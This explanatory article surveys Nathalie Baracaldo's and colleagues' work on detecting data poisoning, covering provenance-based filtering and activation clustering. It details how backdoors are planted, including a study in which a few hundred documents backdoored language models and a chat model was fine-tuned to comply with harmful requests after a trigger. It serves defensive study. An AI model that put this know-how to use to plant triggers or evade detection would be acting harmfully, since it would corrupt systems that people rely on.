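# Nathalie Baracaldo's work on data poisoning and backdoor attacks

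## Data poisoning, backdoors and Baracaldo's research

Nathalie Baracaldo is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. In 2017 and 2018 she helped develop two early methods for detecting data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. One uses the data's origin to detect poisoning, and the other uses traces of tampering in the trained model's internal workings.

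The models are mostly classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of several classes. A training program adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples as closely as possible. The model learns whatever patterns those examples contain, including any that an attacker put there, so someone who can add examples or change labels can influence the model without touching its code.

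Such access is easy to get, because companies buy labels from crowdworkers, gather text from the public web and take readings from sensors on other people's property. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a regulator that places sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which emissions go with bad air. A factory manager wants to stop the model from linking one harmful chemical to bad air, so he releases it beside the sensors on days when the air is likely to be good. The readings are accurate, but they misleadingly associate the chemical with good air.

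### Lowering accuracy and planting a backdoor

The IBM team's 2018 project page, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, separates two aims a poisoner may have. One is to make the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. An owner who tests the model on examples held back from training will see the accuracy drop, even if the cause remains unclear.

Other attackers want the model to misclassify particular inputs, such as labelling a sick patient as healthy. The most troublesome version is the backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that most later work repeats. They started with 8,612 images of American road signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size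 of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training set. Here the stop sign is the source class (what the poisoned example really shows), the speed limit is the target class (the false label), and the yellow square is the trigger.

The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network the researchers had trained on clean data. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

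An accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test images have no yellow squares to trigger it. The owner can't add the squares to the test, because only the attacker knows what the trigger is, and it could be almost any mark in any position. When Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

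In the road-sign case, the averages hid a drop in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square as the trigger and to 76.3% with a small picture of a bomb. A class-by-class check might have made an owner curious, but an owner with no honestly trained network for comparison would have little reason to suspect an attack. With a flower as the trigger, average accuracy was slightly higher than the honestly trained network's.

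Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model trained on untampered data gets them wrong. Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a convenient trigger and then uses the training data to make the model respond to it.

### How little poison is enough

The early experiments poisoned a large share of the training data. The digit attack worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set, a share its inventors considered small. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, could not plant a backdoor in their own road-sign network when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the target class. If attackers always needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the size of the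 largest models' training sets would protect them, because nobody could write enough bad text to affect them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption on language models. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

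They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were too few at any size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

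Gibberish is a mild harm, and in its account of the study Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues found some evidence that it holds for more complex behaviour. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) an existing chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

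Adding clean data can sometimes make poisoning more effective. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found small models that learned nothing from a poisoned dataset on its own but acquired a backdoor when similar clean examples were mixed in. Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the task in general, and that adding clean examples without the trigger leads it to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. A defender who inspects one batch of data in isolation could therefore judge it harmless even though it would create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set.

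### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

No single defence covers all these cases, and the choice of defence depends first on how much of the training process the attacker controls. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the victim pays someone else to train the network or downloads one that is already trained. The attacker runs the training and can change its settings or edit the network's weights directly. Filtering the training data doesn't help this victim, because any copy the victim has is clean.

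Chen and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker or a compromised data supplier, who can alter some of the examples and their labels but does not control the training process or the final model. The defender therefore has the poisoned data and the network trained on it. Activation clustering needs both because it groups the examples in each class by how the network responds to them.

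Some defences rely on a trusted set, meaning examples that the defender has verified as clean. The defender can train a model with and without a suspicious batch of data and compare the two on the trusted set. Verification is expensive because people have to do it. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier backdoor defences, one group of which needed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images for the handwritten-digit task alone. They presented their own method as the first of its kind to need none.

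Measuring accuracy on a trusted set also fails to reveal backdoors, because the set's examples do not contain the trigger. A backdoored model does well on them, so removing the poison brings no improvement that the defender could notice. Chen and colleagues stated that defences that look for a change in accuracy do not apply to backdoors. They included the 2017 provenance method among these defences, although three of its four authors, including Baracaldo, were on their own team.

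Olufowobi, Engel and colleagues, in *Data Provenance Model for Internet of Things (IoT) Systems*, define data provenance as recording, managing and retrieving information about the origin and history of data. For a sensor reading, this might include the device, its software version and the time. Such a record helps against poisoning only if the attacker cannot forge it and controls just some of the sources. Baracaldo and colleagues offer credit cards as a case where both conditions are plausible. A fraudster can misreport transactions to confuse a fraud detector, but cannot change which account a transaction belongs to, and holds only a few accounts. Similarly, the factory manager can alter the air around his own sensors, but the readings will still be recorded as coming from his factory.

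### Activations and the measures of success

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights learned in training, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ. Layer i therefore produces the numbers a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), called its activations, where w_i and b_i are the layer's weights and constants. The network computes its answer directly from the activations of the last hidden layer, which is the one just before the output.

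The digit network of Gu and colleagues takes in an image as 784 pixel values. Its last hidden layer turns these into 512 activations, and the output layer turns those into ten probabilities, one for each digit. Two images can get the same label but produce quite different activations. In their road-sign network, the researchers found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A backdoor that doesn't affect test accuracy may therefore still show up in the network's activations, and activation clustering relies on that possibility.

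A model's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. A detector's accuracy is the share of training examples it correctly sorts into poisoned and clean, and this can be high even when the detector is useless. For example, if 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is right about the other 900, so its accuracy is 90%.

The F1 score corrects for this. It combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags) as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both have to be high for F1 to be high, so the detector that flags nothing scores zero. When Chen and colleagues tried, for comparison, to find poisoned digits by grouping the raw images instead of the activations, they got 58.6% accuracy but an F1 score of only 15.8%.

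Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. For the yellow square, it was the 90.3% given above. An attacker wants a high success rate and normal accuracy on clean inputs. A good defence lowers the success rate without reducing accuracy much.

### Baracaldo's career and her share of the work

Before she studied data poisoning, Baracaldo worked on access control, an older branch of security that deals with the rules for who may use which resources in a computer system. Her first papers, from 2011, include one on access control, according to *Nathalie Baracaldo*, her page in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Several papers between 2012 and 2014 extend those rules, some of them to deal with insiders who abuse their legitimate access. The University of Pittsburgh's *Meet Nathalie Baracaldo, Ph.D. in IS* records that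 she earned her doctorate there in 2016, after earlier degrees at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia.

In the same year, she published two papers with IBM colleagues on provenance for networks of connected sensors, and was first author of the one on securing provenance. This work is fairly closely related to poisoning. A compromised sensor resembles a disloyal employee because the system already accepts what it sends. Until then, provenance records had mainly been used to establish what went wrong after an attack. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed using them to filter the data before a model goes into service.

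The university's profile also describes her as the primary investigator for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. She presumably led only IBM's part, since DARPA programmes usually fund several teams. IBM Research lists her as a senior research scientist and manager of AI Security and Privacy Solutions. Much of her work since 2019 has concerned federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Her 2025 conference papers listed in ML Anthology are about making language models forget selected material and aligning models to several human values at once.

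Baracaldo deserves more credit for the provenance defence than for activation clustering. She is first author of both the 2017 provenance paper and its 2018 successor, with Bryant Chen second on each, and the successor won a best paper award at the conference where the team presented it. Activation clustering was the work of eight people, with Chen as first author, Wilka Carvalho second and Baracaldo third, so the method is not hers alone. She was also tenth of twelve authors on the "Backdoor Game" study, *The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Ashktorab, Dugan and colleagues, 2021), which describes a game for studying backdoor attacks through crowdsourced data.

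## Finding poisoned data by its source

An attacker who has tampered with one sensor has probably tampered with many of its readings. Baracaldo's provenance method therefore evaluates all the data from a source together. It trains one model with that data and one without it, and discards the data if the model trained without it performs better.

### Comparing models with and without each source

The defender first chooses a provenance feature, such as the sensor, the firmware version or the user account. All data points that share a value of that feature form a segment. In the credit-card example, each account's transactions make up one segment. The feature should match how the attacker likely got in. If a flaw in one firmware version exposed many sensors, the defender should group by firmware, because grouping by sensor would spread the poisoned data across many segments.

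The defender also needs a trusted set, which this procedure uses only for testing. Baracaldo and colleagues then take each segment in turn:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data, and a second on the same data without the segment.
2. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
3. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, treat the segment as poisoned and delete it.

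Let D be the untrusted data, Dᵢ the segment and T the trusted set. The defender deletes Dᵢ when accuracy(model trained on D without Dᵢ, T) > accuracy(model trained on D, T). Each deletion takes effect at once, so the defender tests later segments against data that should already be cleaner. The defender then trains the final model on the remaining data.

An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), also judges data by its effect on accuracy. It tests data points one at a time and rejects those that lower accuracy. Nelson and colleagues published it in 2009 in work on spam filters. On its project page, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the IBM team calls the newer method "provenance-based RONI".

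RONI's weakness is that a single point rarely has a measurable effect. On a trusted set of 300 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of a third of a percentage point, so RONI will miss a poisoned point unless it alone changes the model's prediction on at least one example. A hundred poisoned points from the same sensor tend to shift the model in the same direction, so their combined effect is much easier to detect.

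Testing whole segments also takes less training. RONI trains at least one model for every data point, whereas the provenance method retrains once for every segment. With 1,000 readings from ten sensors, that means ten retrainings instead of at least 1,000.

All this assumes that the attacker cannot forge provenance and controls only some of the sources, since compromising all of them would usually be too expensive. An attacker who could forge provenance would spread the poisoned data across uncompromised sources, or make an uncompromised sensor look compromised. In their 2018 paper on sensors, Baracaldo and colleagues suggested fitting each sensor with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing irregularities give it a signature that other chips can't reproduce.

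### Working without a trusted set

Because verifying data is expensive, the 2017 paper also gives a version that needs no trusted set. The defender randomly puts half of each segment into a training set and the other half into an evaluation set. The evaluation set may then contain poison too, which can make a good model look worse than a bad one. The defender again trains one model with the suspect segment and one without it, but leaves that segment out of the evaluation set when comparing them so that a source can't influence its own test. If the model trained without the segment does better, the defender deletes the segment from both sets.

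Baracaldo and colleagues showed why this matters with logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability that an input belongs to a class. Each input was a single number x, and the true probability of class 1 was 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the correct boundary between the classes was x = 0. They drew 200 clean points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. They then added thirty poisoned points from one compromised source, ten at x = 10 and twenty at x = 1, all falsely labelled as class 0.

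The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training set brought the boundary back to −0.20, close to the truth, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation set also contained poisoned points, at x = 1. The retrained model correctly put these points in class 1, but this counted as an error because their false labels said class 0, where the poisoned model had put them. A defender who relied on this comparison would have kept the poison in the training set.

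When the researchers removed the source's points from the evaluation set as well, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the method correctly flagged the source. RONI has no equivalent correction because, without provenance, a defender cannot tell which evaluation points came from the same source as the suspect training points.

### Tests on simulated devices

The 2017 experiments used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The simulated devices each contributed the same number of data points, and each device's data was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. This all-or-nothing split favours the method, because a real attacker could mix poisoned data with accurate readings, and deleting the source would then also remove good data.

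The team compared four models on 5,000 clean test points. One had no defence, one used the provenance method, one used calibrated RONI (an improved version of RONI), and one had "perfect detection", meaning it learned only from the honest points.

The first attack, on synthetic data with two features, flipped the labels of honest points and moved the points towards the other class. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the poison lowered accuracy by 20% on average. The provenance method needed about 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to perfect detection. Calibrated RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

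In the second attack, the model had to tell handwritten fours from zeros, and the attacker repeatedly adjusted the poisoned images to do the most damage. 90 trusted images were enough for a large improvement, and 150 brought the method close to perfect detection. However, the training set had only 120 images, 20 of them poisoned. A defender with 150 verified images could train on those instead, which the team did not test.

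The method can also do harm. The table gives average percentage accuracy under the first attack when each device supplied 50 data points.

| Compromised devices | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance method | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 | 93.06 |
| 20% | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 | 92.98 |
| 30% | 50.15 | 50.62 | 73.02 | 92.64 |
| 40% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 73.84 | 92.70 |
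| 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 92.47 |
| 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 91.36 |

With 10% of devices compromised, the provenance method left the model less accurate than no defence, probably because it discarded good data. The 2017 rule deletes a segment if removing it improves the model even slightly, so data from an uncompromised device can be deleted by chance. Each such mistake removes all 50 of the segment's good points, whereas a mistake by RONI removes only one.

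The trade-off reverses under heavier attacks. Once 30% of devices were compromised, the undefended model and calibrated RONI did little better than guessing between the two classes, while the provenance method remained much more accurate. The gains were uneven, and the jump at 50% has no obvious explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 points per device, neither defence improved accuracy once half the devices were compromised.

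### Calibration and colluding devices

In the 2018 paper, removing a segment had to improve accuracy by more than a set threshold before the defender flagged it, whereas previously any improvement was enough. To set the threshold, the defender measures how much accuracy changes when honest data is removed. In each calibration trial, the defender takes one segment's worth of data from the trusted set, trains models with and without it, and compares their accuracy on the remaining trusted examples. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 trials and set the threshold at the mean change in accuracy plus one standard deviation.

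This threshold is still fairly loose. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 16% of honest segments would exceed it by chance. A defender can raise the threshold to protect honest sources, but will then miss more poisoned ones.

When there are so many segments that removing one hardly matters, the paper recommends picking 10 to 20 at random, training on them with and without the suspect segment, and averaging the results over several repetitions. The suspect segment then makes up a larger share of the data, so its effect is easier to measure. The models can also be trained in parallel.

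The provenance method ran faster than calibrated RONI, but by less than the number of models would suggest. In theory, RONI trains about m times as many models, where m is the average number of points in a segment. *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an IBM patent application filed in July 2018, reports a measured speedup of only two to three times. Calibrated RONI's individual models may have been faster to train, since its baseline sets contained just 20 points. The application also lists the person who labelled a data point as a possible provenance feature, which a company could use to test its crowdworkers one by one.

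In the version without trusted data, compromised devices can also protect one another, because removing a suspect device's data from the evaluation set leaves in any poison from the others. The 2018 paper demonstrates this with two devices, A and B, and the same kind of logistic regression as before. A supplied 40 points at x = 5 and B supplied 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled as class 0. Together, these points moved the boundary from 0 to 4.54.

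When the defender removed A to test it, the boundary moved back towards the truth. B's points in the evaluation set, whose labels the poisoned model had matched, now counted as errors. Measured accuracy dropped from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. Attackers can also place points so that removing an honest device appears to help.

The remedy is to recheck the other devices whenever the method flags one. B's points look like ordinary poison, so the defender can catch B first and then retest A without B's data. For k devices, this raises the number of comparisons from the order of k to the order of k². With 100 devices, about 100 comparisons could become several thousand. The researchers suggest starting with the devices whose data lie closest to the shifted boundary, since both tricks require points there.

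With 300 trusted points and the new threshold, the method improved accuracy even when 70% of the data was poisoned. Without a trusted set, it helped only when less than 25% was poisoned. According to the paper's related-work section, the method can still help at 25%, but in the paper's own results it did no better at that level than no defence. The limit is unsurprising, because models that have learned from the poison score better as the share of poison in the evaluation set rises.

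### Deep networks and backdoors

Both provenance papers tested small datasets with two classes. When Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering later in 2018, they called RONI and the provenance method infeasible for deep neural networks because both require too much retraining. They put the number of retraining runs on the order of the size of the dataset. That is accurate for RONI but too high for the provenance method, which retrains once per segment. Ten extra training runs may be practical for a modest network but are much less so for a large language model, and a dataset drawn from millions of websites or user accounts has far too many segments to test this way.

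Their other objection, that accuracy on a trusted set does not reveal backdoors, is harder to answer. In the 2018 sensor paper, the defender can choose a different performance measure to suit the attacker's likely goal. This could help the air-quality regulator, who can check how the model treats a particular chemical, but not an owner who doesn't know the trigger.

### Authenticating data instead of filtering it

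In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft Research proposed using provenance without statistical tests, which they said inevitably produce false alarms and misses. Their system, VAMP, checks that nobody has changed a dataset since its creator released it.

The creator computes a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The creator puts the hash in a record called a manifest and signs it digitally. A public ledger stores the manifest or its hash, so nobody can replace it unnoticed. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature, recomputes the hash and compares the two hashes. VAMP protects the training software and the finished model in the same way, which the IBM method does not do.

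VAMP can expose someone who swaps files on a server, but not someone who supplies bad data in the first place. The factory manager's readings would pass every check, because the sensors recorded them and nobody changed them afterwards. The IBM method might detect that those readings make the model worse, so a defender could reasonably use both.

Stokes and colleagues cite both provenance papers and say VAMP differs from them because neither used cryptographic hashes to protect the data and software. This is true of the detection procedure itself, but Baracaldo's team assumed that a separate system would already protect the provenance records cryptographically. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets standards for recording the history of digital media, describes an arrangement similar to VAMP's. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* allows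 a dataset's manifest to be stored in a separate file when the dataset has no room for one.

### Provenance in official guidance

Government guidance now recommends tracking provenance, mainly to trace and authenticate data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, includes provenance tracking in the first of its ten recommended practices. It advises organisations to log where data comes from and how it moves through an AI system, and to keep a signed ledger in which users can add entries but not change old ones. The next practices it recommends are using hashes and digital signatures. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the document's intended readers.

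The guidance also describes an attack that undermines the assumption that controlling many sources is expensive. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures there. Controlling enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. If the dataset's curator has published a hash of each original picture, users can detect a replacement because its hash won't match. Data collected by crawling the web has no curated original to compare with, so the agencies suggest accepting data only when many websites carry it, such as the same image with the same caption.

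NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection and data filtering to find poisoned data. Their recommendations don't include training models with and without each source, and none of the 34 works they cite is by Baracaldo. Their sources on provenance include *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), in which the European standards body ETSI reported finding no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for the security of AI data supply chains.

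The American standards agency takes a similar view in its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). It describes RONI, which it misnames "Region of Non-Interest", as an early way of cleaning training data. It suggests using provenance and integrity checks to protect a dataset after cleaning, whereas Baracaldo's team used provenance to do the cleaning. The guide's discussion of poisoning cites activation clustering but neither of the provenance papers.

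## Finding backdoor examples by activation clustering

Since accuracy tests do not expose a backdoor, Chen and colleagues compared the network's activations instead.

A road-sign network with the sticker backdoor labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as speed limits. It detects the features it has learned for speed limits in the real signs, but stop-sign features and the sticker in the others, so the activations that lead to the label should differ.

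The researchers expected a clear difference, because a network with a working backdoor must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should stay close to those of other stop signs. Nothing in training requires the network to distinguish one speed-limit sign from another, so their activations should differ less from each other.

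### Splitting each class in two

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these activations by class.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.

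Grouping by class matters because training pushes the activations of different classes apart. Without this step, k-means would probably separate stop signs from warning signs instead of poisoned examples from clean ones.

In the digit experiments, using only the last hidden layer gave better detection than including earlier ones. Chen and colleagues reasoned that early layers respond to simple visual features, which are little help in detecting whether an image is poisoned and may only add noise.

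The activations are reduced to ten numbers because clustering works poorly in many dimensions. An example can have hundreds of thousands of activations, and with that many dimensions the nearest and farthest points are at similar distances. The reduction uses independent component analysis, which describes the data with a few signals that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. In the team's tests it worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results, so the exact number does not seem to matter much.

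K-means starts with two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried three other clustering methods and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy. However, k-means returns two groups even when the class contains no poison, so the defender still has to check whether one of them is poisoned.

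### Testing the groups

Exclusionary reclassification is the most reliable of the three tests that Chen and colleagues proposed. The defender removes a suspect group, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of examples that the new network assigns to their original label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the group as clean if l/p is above a threshold and as poisoned if it is below. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.

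Suppose that k-means splits 1,000 images labelled "speed limit" into groups of 850 and 150. The defender removes the 150 and trains a new network, which classifies 3 of them as speed limits, 140 as stop signs and 7 as other signs. The score is 3/140, or about 0.02, so the defender flags the group. The result also suggests that the images are really stop signs. If the new network had classified 140 as speed limits and 6 as stop signs, the score would have been about 23 and the defender would not have flagged the group.

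The test works only if k-means has put nearly all the poisoned images in one group. If enough of them stayed in the training data, the new network would learn the backdoor too. It would then classify the removed stop signs as speed limits, and the group would look clean.

Exclusionary reclassification also requires retraining, which was the team's own objection to using the provenance method on deep networks. It needs less retraining than a provenance method with many sources. Testing one group from each of ten classes takes ten extra training runs. The defender could instead remove all ten groups together and retrain once, but that could remove almost half the clean data.

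The other two tests need no retraining. One compares the sizes of the groups. In the experiments, k-means almost always separated more than 99% of the poison from the clean data, so a class with 15% poison split into groups of about 15% and 85%. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. If a defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class, they can therefore flag any group no larger than that share.

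The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the data divide into the two proposed groups. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the score for the class is the average over all examples. A value near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. A high score suggests poison, and the defender flags the smaller group, assuming that the attacker cannot have poisoned more than half the class. For defenders without trusted data to measure the typical score of a clean class, Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

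### Experiments on digits, road signs and film reviews

The team tested the method on three datasets. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they inverted a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each of those images as the next digit up, with nines becoming zeros. They cut the road signs out of LISA, a set of video frames filmed from a moving car, sorted them into five classes, and planted the same Post-it backdoor as Gu and colleagues. The third dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

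With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean, with an F1 score of 99.96%. Results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate with 10% of the data poisoned, but 90.8% accurate at 33%, with an F1 score of 86.4%. The advantage of using activations was therefore larger when less of the data was poisoned.

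Detection was perfect on the road signs, with 15% and 33% poison, and on the reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned. The researchers called the review experiment an initial exploration. They did not test any dataset with much less than 10% poison in the target class, although an attacker would have good reason to use less if it still worked.

Poison is harder to detect in a class that already contains several kinds of example, because k-means might split the class by kind and leave the poison mixed in. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into a single class, "7+", and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes, which also tested whether k-means would separate the three kinds of poison from one another. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly, with an F1 score of 99.68%. It also made no errors on the warning signs, a varied class that includes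 pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, when the poison came from both stop signs and speed limits.

A plot of the 7+ activations supports the team's explanation for this. The poisoned images were grouped together, close to genuine fours, fives and sixes, while the sevens, eights and nines were much less distinct from one another. The network had to distinguish fours from sevens to classify them correctly, but sevens and eights were both in the 7+ class, so it didn't need to separate them.

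### Where the quick tests blur

After separating the poisoned examples, a defender still has to recognise them as poisoned, and the three tests for doing this did not work equally well. The table shows the results for ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Class | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean | Smaller group, poisoned / clean | Silhouette score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
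| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01 / 6.49 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0 / 9.4 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Speed limits | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
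| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification correctly identified every group as poisoned or clean. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so the threshold of 1 separated them by a wide margin. These are the scores Chen and colleagues printed, and some do not match the percentages beside them. For example, none of the poisoned speed-limit images kept their label, which would make that score 0 instead of 0.13. None of the discrepancies would move a score across the threshold.

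The test was less reliable at identifying the poison's source class. The new network classified only 45% of the poisoned images labeled as speed limits as stop signs and assigned the rest to wrong classes, perhaps because it had never seen a sign with a Post-it note. In the other nine classes, it assigned at least 90% of the poisoned images to their source class.

Group size was a less reliable sign of poisoning. The poisoned warning-sign class split 29/71, because the team had used 30% poison to help the network learn two backdoors at once. The clean fours and the clean 7+ class both split 30/70. A defender who assumed at most 20% poison would have missed the poisoned class, and one who allowed for 33% would have flagged both clean classes.

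Warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without poison, so the score could not distinguish the poisoned class from the clean one. This tie is an exception to Chen and colleagues' statement that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes when clean. A threshold of 0.12 would have missed two of the ten poisoned classes and flagged no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.10 would have caught one of the two but also flagged three clean classes. The team concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best automatic test.

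### Inspecting and repairing the data

A person can often quickly confirm that a suspicious group contains backdoor examples. For images, Chen and colleagues suggested arranging small copies of the group's images in a mosaic, or averaging them into one image. The average of one group labeled as zeros clearly showed a nine.

For text, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds words which tend to occur together. It summarised the negative reviews as follows:

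- The larger group, with 4,798 reviews, had topics containing words such as "bad", "dull" and "never".
- The smaller group, with 479 reviews, had "travelerthehors" (the signature, shortened by the software) at the head of both topics, along with "good", "fun" and "funni".

One review in the smaller group read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse". Even someone who did not recognise the signature as a trigger would find such praise odd in a review labelled negative.

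Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, the simplest repair is to delete them and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues proposed a faster method, in which the defender corrects the labels on the poisoned examples and continues training the existing network on them. The network then learns that a four with the pixel pattern is still a four. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the relabelled images alone, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

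Before the repair, a network trained on data that was 33% poisoned had an error rate between 31% and 35% on every digit. Afterwards, no digit's error rate was above 1.6%. The test set mixed poisoned and clean images, so these figures are not attack success rates. If the test set contained about as much poison as the training set, the network probably misclassified nearly all the poisoned images before the repair and very few afterwards.

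To relabel poisoned images, the defender must know their source class. This is easy when all the poisoned images in a group come from one class, but a group that mixes stop signs and speed limit signs cannot take a single new label. The defender would have to relabel those images individually or delete them.

### The toolbox version

IBM released activation clustering as free software before the paper appeared in November 2018. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced the method at Black Hat USA, a security conference, as part of a Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. The release notes, Trusted-AI's *ART 0.3.0*, list a worked example on MNIST. The repair method came later, according to the notes for Trusted-AI's *ART 0.7.0*.

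Baracaldo is one of twelve people who wrote the library's white paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018). IBM moved the project to LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, in July 2020, according to the project's website.

The current documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison*, leaves several choices to the user:

- the number of groups per class, which was two in the paper
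- the method for reducing the activations, which can be principal component analysis, a fast version of independent component analysis, or t-SNE (a technique used mainly for plotting data)
- the number of dimensions to keep
- the rule for picking out poisoned groups, either "smaller" or "distance"
- an optional threshold for exclusionary reclassification.

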